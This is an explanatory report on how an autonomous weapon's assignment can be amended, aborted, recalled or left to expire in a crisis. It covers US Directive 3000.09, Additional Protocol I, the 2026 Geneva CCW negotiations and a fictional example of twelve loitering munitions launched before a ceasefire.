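# Human control over delegated military tasks: how an autonomous weapon's assignment can be changed or withdrawn in a crisis

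## What it means to assign a task to a weapon and to withdraw it

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Most are used to shoot down missiles and aircraft approaching ships and bases, but some are small aircraft that can search an area for hours. Before launch, people give the weapon an assignment that specifies the targets it may attack, the area, the period and the number of attacks. Withdrawal means ending that assignment before it is complete, either by an order sent after launch or by a rule set in advance. Withdrawal matters most in a crisis, when a government may want its forces to stop at short notice and may have no working radio link to weapons already in the air.

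### How a weapon acts on an order given hours earlier

Loitering munitions are the clearest example of the mechanism. A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it attacks, is recalled or runs out of fuel. Some attack radars. According to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), these weapons have autonomous modes that rely on a pre-programmed radio-frequency signature. In outline, planners load a description of the radar's transmissions and the boundaries of the search area. After launch, the aircraft circles over that area while its software compares each transmission it receives with the stored description. If one matches, and the radar lies within the limits of the assignment, the aircraft dives on it. Nobody at the launching unit has to do anything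 between launch and attack. The ICRC found that existing weapons of this sort generally run simple, rule-based programs.

The user therefore decides at launch, and chooses a kind of target rather than a particular one. The ICRC calls the stored description a "general target profile". Because the profile is general, the user does not know which object the weapon will attack, or exactly when and where. If the target is a radar, the enemy crew largely determines the timing, because a munition of this design cannot home in on the radar until they transmit. The order may be three hours old by then, but the software applies it just as it would have in the first minute.

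A missile sent to fixed coordinates may fly for a long time, but the delay does not make it autonomous, because its user chose the target, the place and the time before firing. The ICRC puts such weapons in a different class for this reason. The difference matters for withdrawal because an officer who wants to stop the missile knows what it will hit and roughly how many minutes remain, while one who wants to stop a loitering munition has to assume that its next attack could begin at any moment.

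A remotely piloted drone, by contrast, depends on a continuous link to an operator, who flies it, identifies the target and fires. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this link as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. It also puts the crew for a single small strike drone in Ukraine at three to six people.

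That weakness is a safeguard for anyone trying to stop an attack. The strike needs a person to keep acting, so the person can prevent it by doing nothing, and a broken link will usually prevent it too. An autonomous weapon attacks unless an order gets through or a preset rule stops it. Armed forces want autonomy largely because it keeps weapons useful under jamming, which is also why an assignment can be so hard to withdraw.

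### The US categories and the "loop"

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (US Congressional Research Service, 2026). The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy radar emitters as early as the 1990s, arguably meets this definition, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026).

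An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements before damage reaches an unacceptable level. Like other autonomous weapons, it selects and engages targets without further input. A typical example is a ship's air-defence system in automatic mode, which the crew watch and can switch off.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, fit this definition. An operator flew the munition and selected the target, and the guidance system could then continue the pursuit even if the connection dropped.

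Two loitering munitions can fall into different categories depending on who picks the target. The classification depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which the directive limits to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, excluding a general class or a specific model. An order to attack one identified radar battery is therefore a semi-autonomous task, but an order to attack any radar of that model within a given area is an autonomous one.

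The line between a semi-autonomous and an autonomous task can be crossed during a flight. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it does search, its software selects the targets, and a task that began as semi-autonomous becomes close to autonomous without a new order. An assignment can therefore become outdated even when the politics of the war have not changed.

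Academic writers more often describe control in terms of a decision loop. A human is "in the loop" if an attack cannot proceed until a person approves it, and "on the loop" if it proceeds unless a person stops it. Just Security roughly matches the first to the semi-autonomous category and the second to the operator-supervised one. The match is inexact because a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous, even though a person is in the loop only when choosing the target and approves nothing after launch.

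Human control depends as much on procedure as on engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and by some measures they could run a whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator makes the final choice to engage or abort, which puts a human in the loop. Because operators can still make the final choice on a drone capable of acting alone, outside claims about fielded weapons are hard to check. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in 2025, as autonomous. CSIS calls it fully autonomous but says in the same passage that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform.

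According to the ICRC, a supervisor on the loop needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. When the weapon is a distant aircraft, jamming removes the mechanism and usually much of the awareness, because the operator follows events over the same link. A person who is on the loop at launch can therefore lose that role an hour later, even though the weapon itself hasn't changed.

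The US definition of operator-supervised weapons partly addresses this problem. It requires that operators be able to intervene even when the system fails, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, the two passages cast doubt on whether a munition that can be stopped only through a single radio link qualifies as operator-supervised, though the directive does not state this explicitly.

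These definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December. CSIS wants the update to cover the software that assigns targets to many weapons at once, as well as the weapons. This matters for withdrawal because cancelling one munition's task achieves little if the software can issue another.

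### Amendment, abort, recall and expiry

Official texts tend to use broad words for stopping a weapon. The US directive refers to terminating engagements and deactivating functions. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require "methods for intervention or termination", in the wording of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does not define amendment, abort, recall or expiry. They are worth distinguishing because they leave a weapon in different states.

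An amendment changes the terms of an assignment while the weapon continues to carry it out. A commander might shrink the search area, remove one type of radar from the target list or set an earlier end time. The weapon must be able to receive and apply the new limits in flight. If only some weapons in a group receive the change, the rest continue under the old terms, and the commander has two assignments running at once.

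An abort is an order that stops an attack already under way but leaves the weapon's assignment unchanged. A munition that breaks off its dive can climb, resume circling and attack a different radar ten minutes later, still within that assignment.

A recall ends the assignment and either brings the weapon back or makes it harmless. Some loitering munitions cannot land, so recalling them means crashing them in a safe place or disarming their warheads. Someone must have chosen the place and built the disarming mechanism beforehand.

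Expiry is the automatic end of an assignment at a set time or under set conditions. It needs no message, so jamming the command link cannot block it. Its disadvantage is that the assignment can end while the commander is still fighting. A renewable assignment is a variant that expires unless a human repeatedly confirms it, so losing the link ends the mission. This is a useful safeguard after a ceasefire, but during fighting it lets an enemy end the mission by jamming the link.

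Only recall and expiry withdraw an assignment. Amendments and aborts leave it in force, so a commander who tried to carry out a ceasefire with aborts alone would have to stop each attack as it began, until the weapons ran out of fuel.

Every order sent by radio is subject to a cut-off point, the last moment at which it can still prevent a particular attack. Each attack has its own cut-off point. Once a munition attacking a radar has passed it, a recall can no longer save that radar but can still save others in the area. If the weapon can no longer receive orders, the outcome depends on its lost-link default, which is what people have set it to do in that situation.

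### What a crisis adds

An assignment records what a government wanted at the moment of launch. Two governments can agree to a ceasefire in one telephone call, but the agreement affects a munition only after officers have turned it into an order, passed it down the chain of command and transmitted it to the aircraft. Until then, a munition that is working correctly will still attack its assigned radar, even if destroying it might now restart the fighting. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Better engineering can make a munition much more reliable without helping when its orders are out of date.

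The US directive does not make clear whether such an attack is an unintended engagement. It defines the term as force that hits people or things that the commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". The commanders in this case intended to hit radars of that type when they launched the weapon but no longer intended it when the weapon struck, and the definition does not specify which moment matters.

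Links are also likely to fail at this time. A side that expects air attack has good reason to jam them, and its crews may keep jamming after a ceasefire because they have not heard of it or do not trust it. The jamming may then block the order that would spare their own radars.

Time is short on the launching side as well. A munition's final dive may last well under a minute, and before stopping it, people have to establish that the ceasefire is real, that it covers the area and that they have the authority to act. Some of the evidence is ambiguous. A radar that transmits after the ceasefire may be preparing to guide a missile, or its crew may be watching for violations or may not know that the war has paused. The signal is the same in each case, so a profile that describes only the signal cannot distinguish between them.

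### An invented example

The following case is fictional. Its numbers make it possible to compare different ways of keeping control.

| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| Weapons | Twelve loitering munitions |
| Cruise speed | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| Endurance | Four hours from launch, or 432 km of flight |
| Area of the assignment | 40 by 25 km (1,000 km²) |
| Targets | Radars of a described type inside that area |
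| Ceasefire | 90 minutes after launch |
| Command link at that time | Jammed |

These are autonomous weapons under the US definitions, because the assignment specifies a type of radar and the software chooses the individual radars. Operators can supervise the weapons while the link works, but at the ceasefire it is down, and the operators cannot tell when it will return.

A munition still in the air at that moment has fuel for another 150 minutes, enough to fly 270 km. It can fly the length of the area in about 22 minutes. Until its fuel runs out, it may attack any radar of the right type that begins to transmit within reach, under an order the government no longer wants carried out.

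Control over an autonomous weapon's assignment depends on who can stop the weapon, by what means, and until when. Stopping it can require authority as well as access to a transmitter, and the officer with the right to cancel the assignment and the operator at the console may be different people in different places. The means include whatever the planners built in before launch, which may be all that is left once the communications link is lost. The last moment at which the weapon can be stopped differs for each attack.

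## What the law and military policy require

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The duty to stop an attack that has gone wrong comes from the general law of armed conflict, and armed forces add their own policies, such as US Directive 3000.09. Governments have discussed a dedicated agreement in Geneva for more than a decade.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The closest thing to a legal rule on withdrawing a weapon's assignment is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

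Before an attack, Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods. Many governments understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The duty to cancel an attack applies later, when new information arrives. The wording of that duty doesn't include "feasible" or specify who must act.

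Suppose that two hours after the launch of the twelve munitions, the enemy parks a radar in the courtyard of an occupied apartment block. The radar is still a military target, but the harm to the residents may now be excessive. If officers on the launching side see the move in satellite images, they must stop the attack on that radar if they can. The duty does not arise if nobody sees the move, because the risk to the residents has not become apparent. The munition cannot detect that risk itself, because its software compares radio signals and has no information about apartment blocks.

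The rule is poorly suited to a ceasefire, because a military radar does not become a civilian object when two governments agree to stop fighting. A lawyer could argue that destroying the radar no longer offers the definite military advantage that the Protocol's definition of a military objective requires, but that argument is indirect. The obligation to stop comes mainly from the ceasefire agreement.

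Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, the parties to an armistice, the more formal kind of truce, must notify their troops "in good time", and hostilities stop on notification or on a fixed date. A serious violation allows the other side to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting immediately. The drafters had in mind soldiers who could receive a message. In the example, negotiators who knew about the munitions could set the ceasefire to begin 150 minutes after they agreed it, when the last of the fuel would have run out. But they would have to admit to the other side that the weapons were in the air and could not be contacted.

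### Whether the duty requires a live link

Article 57 does not settle whether an attacker must keep a working link to a weapon so that it can cancel the attack.

The argument for a link to the weapon is that a duty to cancel an attack means little if the attacker has already made cancelling impossible. Someone must be able to learn that the situation has changed and act on it. On this reading, an attacker who launches a weapon that will search for hours and cannot be called off has in effect abandoned the duty in advance.

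The argument against requiring that weapons be recallable starts from weapons that are plainly lawful. Nobody can recall an artillery shell or a ballistic missile, and Article 57 has never banned either. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises when a reason to stop becomes apparent, and on this view it binds only people who can still stop the attack. Everything else falls under the precautions required before launch. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, offers some support for this view. Its version of the rule requires each party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, a qualification that the Protocol's text lacks.

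The comparison with shells is limited because little can change in the minute or two before a shell lands. A loitering munition may attack hours after launch, at a place its user never looked at.

Much therefore depends on what counts as "the attack". The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". If the whole four-hour mission is one attack, the planners can verify the targets once, before launch, by checking that every radar of the described type in the area is likely to be military. If each dive is a separate attack, a check at launch seems inadequate for a dive in the fourth hour, and the argument for keeping some way to intervene is much stronger.

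On the more defensible reading, the law does not require a communications link to every weapon, but an attacker who can do less after launch must take more precautions beforehand, such as choosing a shorter period of operation or an area with no civilians. If planners have a recallable munition that would do the job equally well, the duty to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons points towards using it.

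Governments have raised versions of this dispute publicly. At the Geneva talks on September 4, 2026, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The delegate added that the obligations in the Geneva text apply to each state only to the extent that it already has them, and that Turkey was not accepting them as settled customary law. Neither Turkey nor the United States is a party to Additional Protocol I. Since 2021, the ICRC has asked governments for new rules that would guarantee human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". That request weakens the argument that existing law already requires a link, although the ICRC presents the new rules partly as a clarification.

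### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon

US policy is more specific than the treaty. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, area and other limits consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

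A munition that is about to pursue a radar across the boundary of its area can either break off or request operator input, provided its link is working. If the link is jammed, it cannot request input, so the directive permits it only to break off. The directive therefore settles what a weapon at the edge of its limits should do when it loses contact with its operator.

At the 90-minute ceasefire, by contrast, all twelve munitions are within their assigned area and period, and their targets match the description. Arguably, the commander's intentions have changed and the weapons can no longer act consistently with them. But the software contains only the intentions loaded before launch, so the rule protects against an outdated order only to the extent that the planners turned their intentions into limits a machine can check.

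It also refers to terminating an engagement, which is closer to an abort than a recall, so a munition that breaks off an attack and then resumes its search has met the requirement.

Another provision requires the operator's controls to include "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". This rule covers the interface and doesn't specify a range, time limit or level of jamming, so a system with excellent controls could satisfy it even if its radio link were jammed. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". This principle doesn't help much in the example, because the munitions are behaving as intended.

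### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will end an engagement or request operator input when it cannot stay within its limits, and that operators have clear ways to deactivate it. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, missions or operating environment requires a new review.

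The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks, provided the targets are objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against objects;
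- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

The twelve munitions fit none of these exemptions. They go out to attack radars, so they would need both approvals even if an operator supervised them throughout. The exemptions for defence make sense where the supervisor sits a few metres from the weapon and can switch it off by hand. But the 2023 text also covers "networked" defence, including cases where the weapon is not at the installation it protects. A supervisor working over a network depends on a link that an enemy can jam.

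In cases of "urgent military need", any one of four named officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The design rules still apply, so a weapon fielded in a hurry must terminate an engagement or seek operator input when those rules require it, and must have deactivation procedures. But senior officials no longer have to confirm this before the weapon enters service. Officials are most likely to request a waiver in a crisis, when the weapon is also most likely to need withdrawing.

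### The lost-communications rule of 2012

The first version of the directive, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, with "degraded or lost communications", they would engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A drone that lost contact could finish the attack its operator had ordered but could not select and attack a new target.

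The 2023 text has no such sentence. Other changes work in both directions.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits a weapon must keep, or else terminate or ask | Time | Time, area and other environmental and operational constraints |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | Must not choose new targets | No equivalent rule |
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | "Ensure" the required behaviour | Provide "sufficient confidence" in it |
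| Waiver and legal review | The waiver could not lift the legal review | The waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate provision still requires legal review |

The rule's absence probably matters less in practice than it seems to. The 2012 directive required senior review for weapons that broke the rule, because they fell outside the pre-approved categories, but officials could still approve them. The 2023 exemption has much the same effect. It covers a semi-autonomous weapon only if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, so a drone designed to start picking its own targets when the link fails would still need senior review.

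However, the Pentagon gave up a plain design requirement that engineers in 2012 could build to and test. What should happen when a weapon loses its link now depends on how officials classify the weapon and what its makers intended. The old rule also never covered weapons like the twelve munitions, which are autonomous from launch. Neither version of the directive sets a specific rule for what should happen when those weapons lose their link.

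### The 2026 memorandum and control by vendors

The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the US government had published no new version by late September. None appears to have been published since, so the 2023 text still applies, though it may soon be replaced. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggested that the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

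The memorandum requires the national security agencies to adopt only AI designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". By that definition, the munitions in the example stop being controllable when the jamming starts, because their operators can no longer monitor or correct them. It is less clear whether this would breach the policy, because the requirement concerns how agencies design and choose systems, and the definition sets no time limit and doesn't mention jamming. Robustness means maintaining performance even outside the intended operating conditions. If the Pentagon applied this requirement to the controls as well as to the weapon, the revised directive would have to address lost links directly.

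The same part of the memorandum requires agencies to make sure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer therefore could not keep a remote off switch for munitions it had sold. This leaves the power to withdraw an assignment within the chain of command, and the armed forces must build and maintain every means of stopping the weapon themselves.

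Including adversaries in that sentence may have an unintended effect. An enemy that can jam the renewal signal can end a mission that runs under a renewable assignment. On a strict reading, that gives an adversary the capability to prevent the use of the system. The drafters were probably thinking of cyberattacks and suppliers, but a programme office that wanted to avoid renewable assignments could cite the passage.

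The background to the memorandum is a commercial dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The memorandum names no company, but it directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with firms that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It allows exceptions of up to one year. Crowell reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

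Anthropic's contract conditions would have limited which assignments the military could give its models, but they would not have given an officer any extra means of stopping a munition after launch. The memorandum treats both refusing a use in a contract and switching off a weapon in flight as threats to the chain of command. Beyond the general requirement of controllability, it does not require commanders to keep a means of withdrawal.

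### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn part of this policy into law. The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require "methods for intervention or termination". If this became law, the Pentagon could no longer delete the requirement in a routine revision, as it did with the 2012 rule on lost communications, and the deputy secretary could not waive it unless the statute allowed that.

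But the wording is loose. Because of the "or", a weapon that an operator can redirect but cannot shut down might comply. The text also does not clearly require the methods to work under jamming. It is still only a committee proposal, which will bind the Pentagon if the requirement survives negotiations between the House and Senate and the president signs the final bill.

### The text negotiated in Geneva

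International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) was to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), its working draft of December 18, contains two provisions that directly concern withdrawing a weapon's assignment.

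Under one provision of the draft, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission. The draft doesn't define how large a change must be to count as significant. If a munition's software moves the edge of its 40 by 25 km area by one kilometre to follow a radar, people could disagree about whether the change is significant, and twenty such changes could take the weapon well outside the original area.

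On September 4, Turkey's delegate interpreted the equivalent paragraph, by then numbered 36D, as permitting autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". On that reading, if a planner authorises a wide range of adjustments before launch, the software can make all of them and still comply. The provision, which stops a machine from changing its own task, does not require anyone to ensure that a commander can change it.

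Under the draft's other provision, states should ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Similar mechanisms appear in the law on landmines. The "and/or" avoids the dispute over Article 57, since a state can comply with a live link, an automatic mechanism or both. The text sets no deadline for the automatic mechanism, so munitions that destroyed themselves when their fuel ran out would arguably qualify. In the example, they could go on attacking radars for two and a half hours after the ceasefire.

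Both provisions are also recommendations. The draft uses "should" for them, but describes human judgment and control in general as "needed" to comply with the law.

The group adopted its final report by consensus late on September 4, 2026. Before the adoption, the chair recorded that delegations understood the report's description of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had, according to the same United Nations transcript. The US exemption instead depends on how a weapon is "intended" to function. A drone that normally waits for its operator, but can pick targets itself when the link fails, would more clearly count as autonomous under the Geneva description.

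### Disagreement over "human control"

The United States has long objected to "human control" as a legal standard. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explained that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. That standard is easier to meet before launch. An officer can exercise careful judgment in launching the twelve munitions and have no control over them an hour and a half later.

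The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the last session the wording had changed to "control and human judgment", which, read literally, applies "human" only to judgment. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one on the understanding that humans exercise the control. The delegate did not say who had asked for the change, so attributing it to Washington would be a guess.

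Reports name the countries behind some other changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a Washington Post investigation, reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. 谭, drawing on the same investigation, adds that requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation and for ethical considerations were also removed. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers to the final day, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. 谭 does not mention the deactivation clause among the deletions, but gives only examples.

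The Post also noted that several of the deleted provisions resemble requirements in the 2023 US directive. American diplomats were removing these ideas from an international text while their own armed forces still had to follow them and the Pentagon was rewriting the directive. The deletions may hint at the direction of the revision, or they may equally reflect the older American view that such matters belong in national policy. It will not be clear which until the new directive is issued.

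The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a legally binding treaty in August 2026, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, and many governments agree. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty. The counts measure different things, since a government can want a treaty without liking this draft, but supporters clearly had a majority of the convention's members within reach.

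A majority is not enough in the CCW, which decides by consensus.

### The outcome in November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16 and ended early on Saturday, November 21. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and openly criticizes both countries.

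The original plan was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", but both had been removed by half past three. Russia had reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

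States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms the verb "elaborate", the target date of 2028 and that states did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively.

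For withdrawing a weapon's assignment, the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate may matter more than the removal of "negotiate". Delegates can still discuss deactivation and letting only humans change mission parameters, but the new mandate does not require them to make either a rule, and any one of the 128 members can block such a rule. Until at least 2028, a commander who wants to know whether a munition must be recallable will have to consult Article 57 or customary law, and national policy.

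## Setting the limits of the assignment before launch

Neither the law nor US policy guarantees that officers can communicate with a weapon after launch, so the order they write beforehand may be all that restrains it. The order also determines how much a government would have to withdraw. Permission to attack every radar in a province for four hours leaves much more to cancel than permission to attack one model of radar for an hour.

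The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal position paper, states that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its assigned area and at any time in its assigned period, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits that reduce the number of possible strikes. If ceasefire talks are already under way at launch, a truce is surely a foreseeable change, and it may remove the military advantage that makes a radar a lawful target. On this reading, planners should choose limits they could still defend if the talks succeeded.

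### What each limit costs

The Geneva draft lists four limits: types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. Planners can also add conditions that suspend the task, but each limit or condition reduces the commander's options.

The first limit to set is the target description. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes American practice in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The weapons carry a library of approved targets and attack nothing outside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the library to contain only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, because their status changes little between launch and strike. By contrast, a civilian truck that an army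 has borrowed to move soldiers is a target only while it is moving them.

A narrow target description can make a weapon very safe, but the weapon will miss any target that doesn't match it, including a familiar radar whose crew has altered its signal. The CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979, listened for one type of submarine and ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Work rates its risk of hitting the wrong target as extremely low. But the description would not have stopped the mine from attacking a Soviet submarine after a ceasefire, because the submarine would have sounded the same as before.

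Limiting a weapon to a fixed area makes moving targets harder to hit, because they can escape by leaving it. At 40 km/h, a truck-mounted radar can cross the 25 km width of the area in the example in under 40 minutes. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s shows why planners are tempted to set a large area. If it found no ship where it expected one, it searched all the water the ship could have reached since launch. Doubling the time since launch quadruples that area, so a commander who wants a small area needs fresh intelligence or a fast weapon.

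A shorter assignment is the simplest protection against an outdated order. With four hours' endurance, the twelve munitions can provide 48 weapon-hours of searching, where a weapon-hour is one munition searching for one hour with permission to attack. If the planners set the assignment to expire after two hours, only 30 minutes of it remain at the ceasefire. But this halves the searching even if no ceasefire comes. Radar crews who guess the period can also keep their radars off until it ends.

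The twelve munitions can make at most twelve attacks, because each destroys itself when it strikes. A lower limit is hard to enforce once they are in the air. To stop after four attacks, the munitions would have to signal each attack to one another, and jamming might prevent that. The planners could instead launch only four, but four could do only a third of the searching, and the enemy's defences could concentrate on fewer aircraft.

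Conditions that suspend the task are useful only if the software can check them. Planners might forbid attacks when satellite navigation becomes unreliable, since a munition that cannot tell where it is may have left its assigned area. An enemy who discovers this condition can protect every radar in the area by jamming satellite navigation.

### Intent, and what a person can infer from it

Orders to people contain a safeguard that these limits lack, because a subordinate who understands the commander's intent and the rules of engagement can recognise when an instruction has stopped making sense. Besides the task, a military order normally states the commander's intent, which is the purpose of the operation and the situation the commander wants at the end. Rules of engagement, which usually come from higher authority, govern when, where and against whom forces may use force.

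The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* describes a style of leadership in which commanders delegate authority and subordinates act on a shared understanding of intent. Subordinates are expected to use initiative when "existing orders no longer fit the situation". The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) contrasts mission command with prescriptive command, in which subordinates follow detailed instructions strictly and wait for new ones when events overtake the plan. An autonomous weapon whose communications are jammed is an extreme case of prescriptive command, because it carries out its instructions exactly and cannot receive new ones.

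*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts an attack over Serbia in April 1999 that shows how a person can depart from an order. Two American F-15E crews had orders to destroy a mobile early-warning radar. One aircraft launched a weapon at coordinates from headquarters, and its weapons officer steered it using an infrared picture. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Nobody had sent a new order, but the officer inferred that the people who had supplied the coordinates would not want to hit a church.

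Such inferences depend on information, which the officer had. An infantry company that hasn't heard about a ceasefire may also keep fighting. But soldiers who hear about it know what to do even if their orders don't mention ceasefires, whereas software needs an explicit instruction because, as Scharre puts it, autonomous systems cannot "step outside their instructions".

Planners have to translate their intent into limits that the munitions can check with a sensor or a clock. "Protect tonight's air raid" can become an instruction to stop attacking at 02:00, when the last aircraft should be home. "Only while the two countries are fighting" is harder to translate, because nothing in a radar's signal indicates whether they still are.

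Under Australian doctrine, subordinates brief the plan back to their commander, because the commander may otherwise expect a different battle from the one they fight. The planners could do the same for a weapon by telling the commander what the limits loaded into it would allow at minute 30, at minute 200 and after a ceasefire. If the munitions would attack in all three cases, the commander may want different limits.

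### Damage before people regain control

Scharre assesses the danger of an autonomous system by the damage it could do before a person can correct it, which he calls its damage potential. For a weapon, this depends on:

- its warhead and the kind of target it attacks;
- the time between a failure and the correction;
- how quickly it can attack again;
- how much ammunition it carries;
- how far it can reach.

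Scharre illustrates the point with two weapons that home on radar signals. The HARM, an American missile, needs a known or likely radar to aim at and flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its users may be unable to recall it. Each can destroy one target at most. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have more than thirty times as long to find a wrong target, over a much wider area. An autonomous drone carrying several missiles would be more dangerous than either, because it could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

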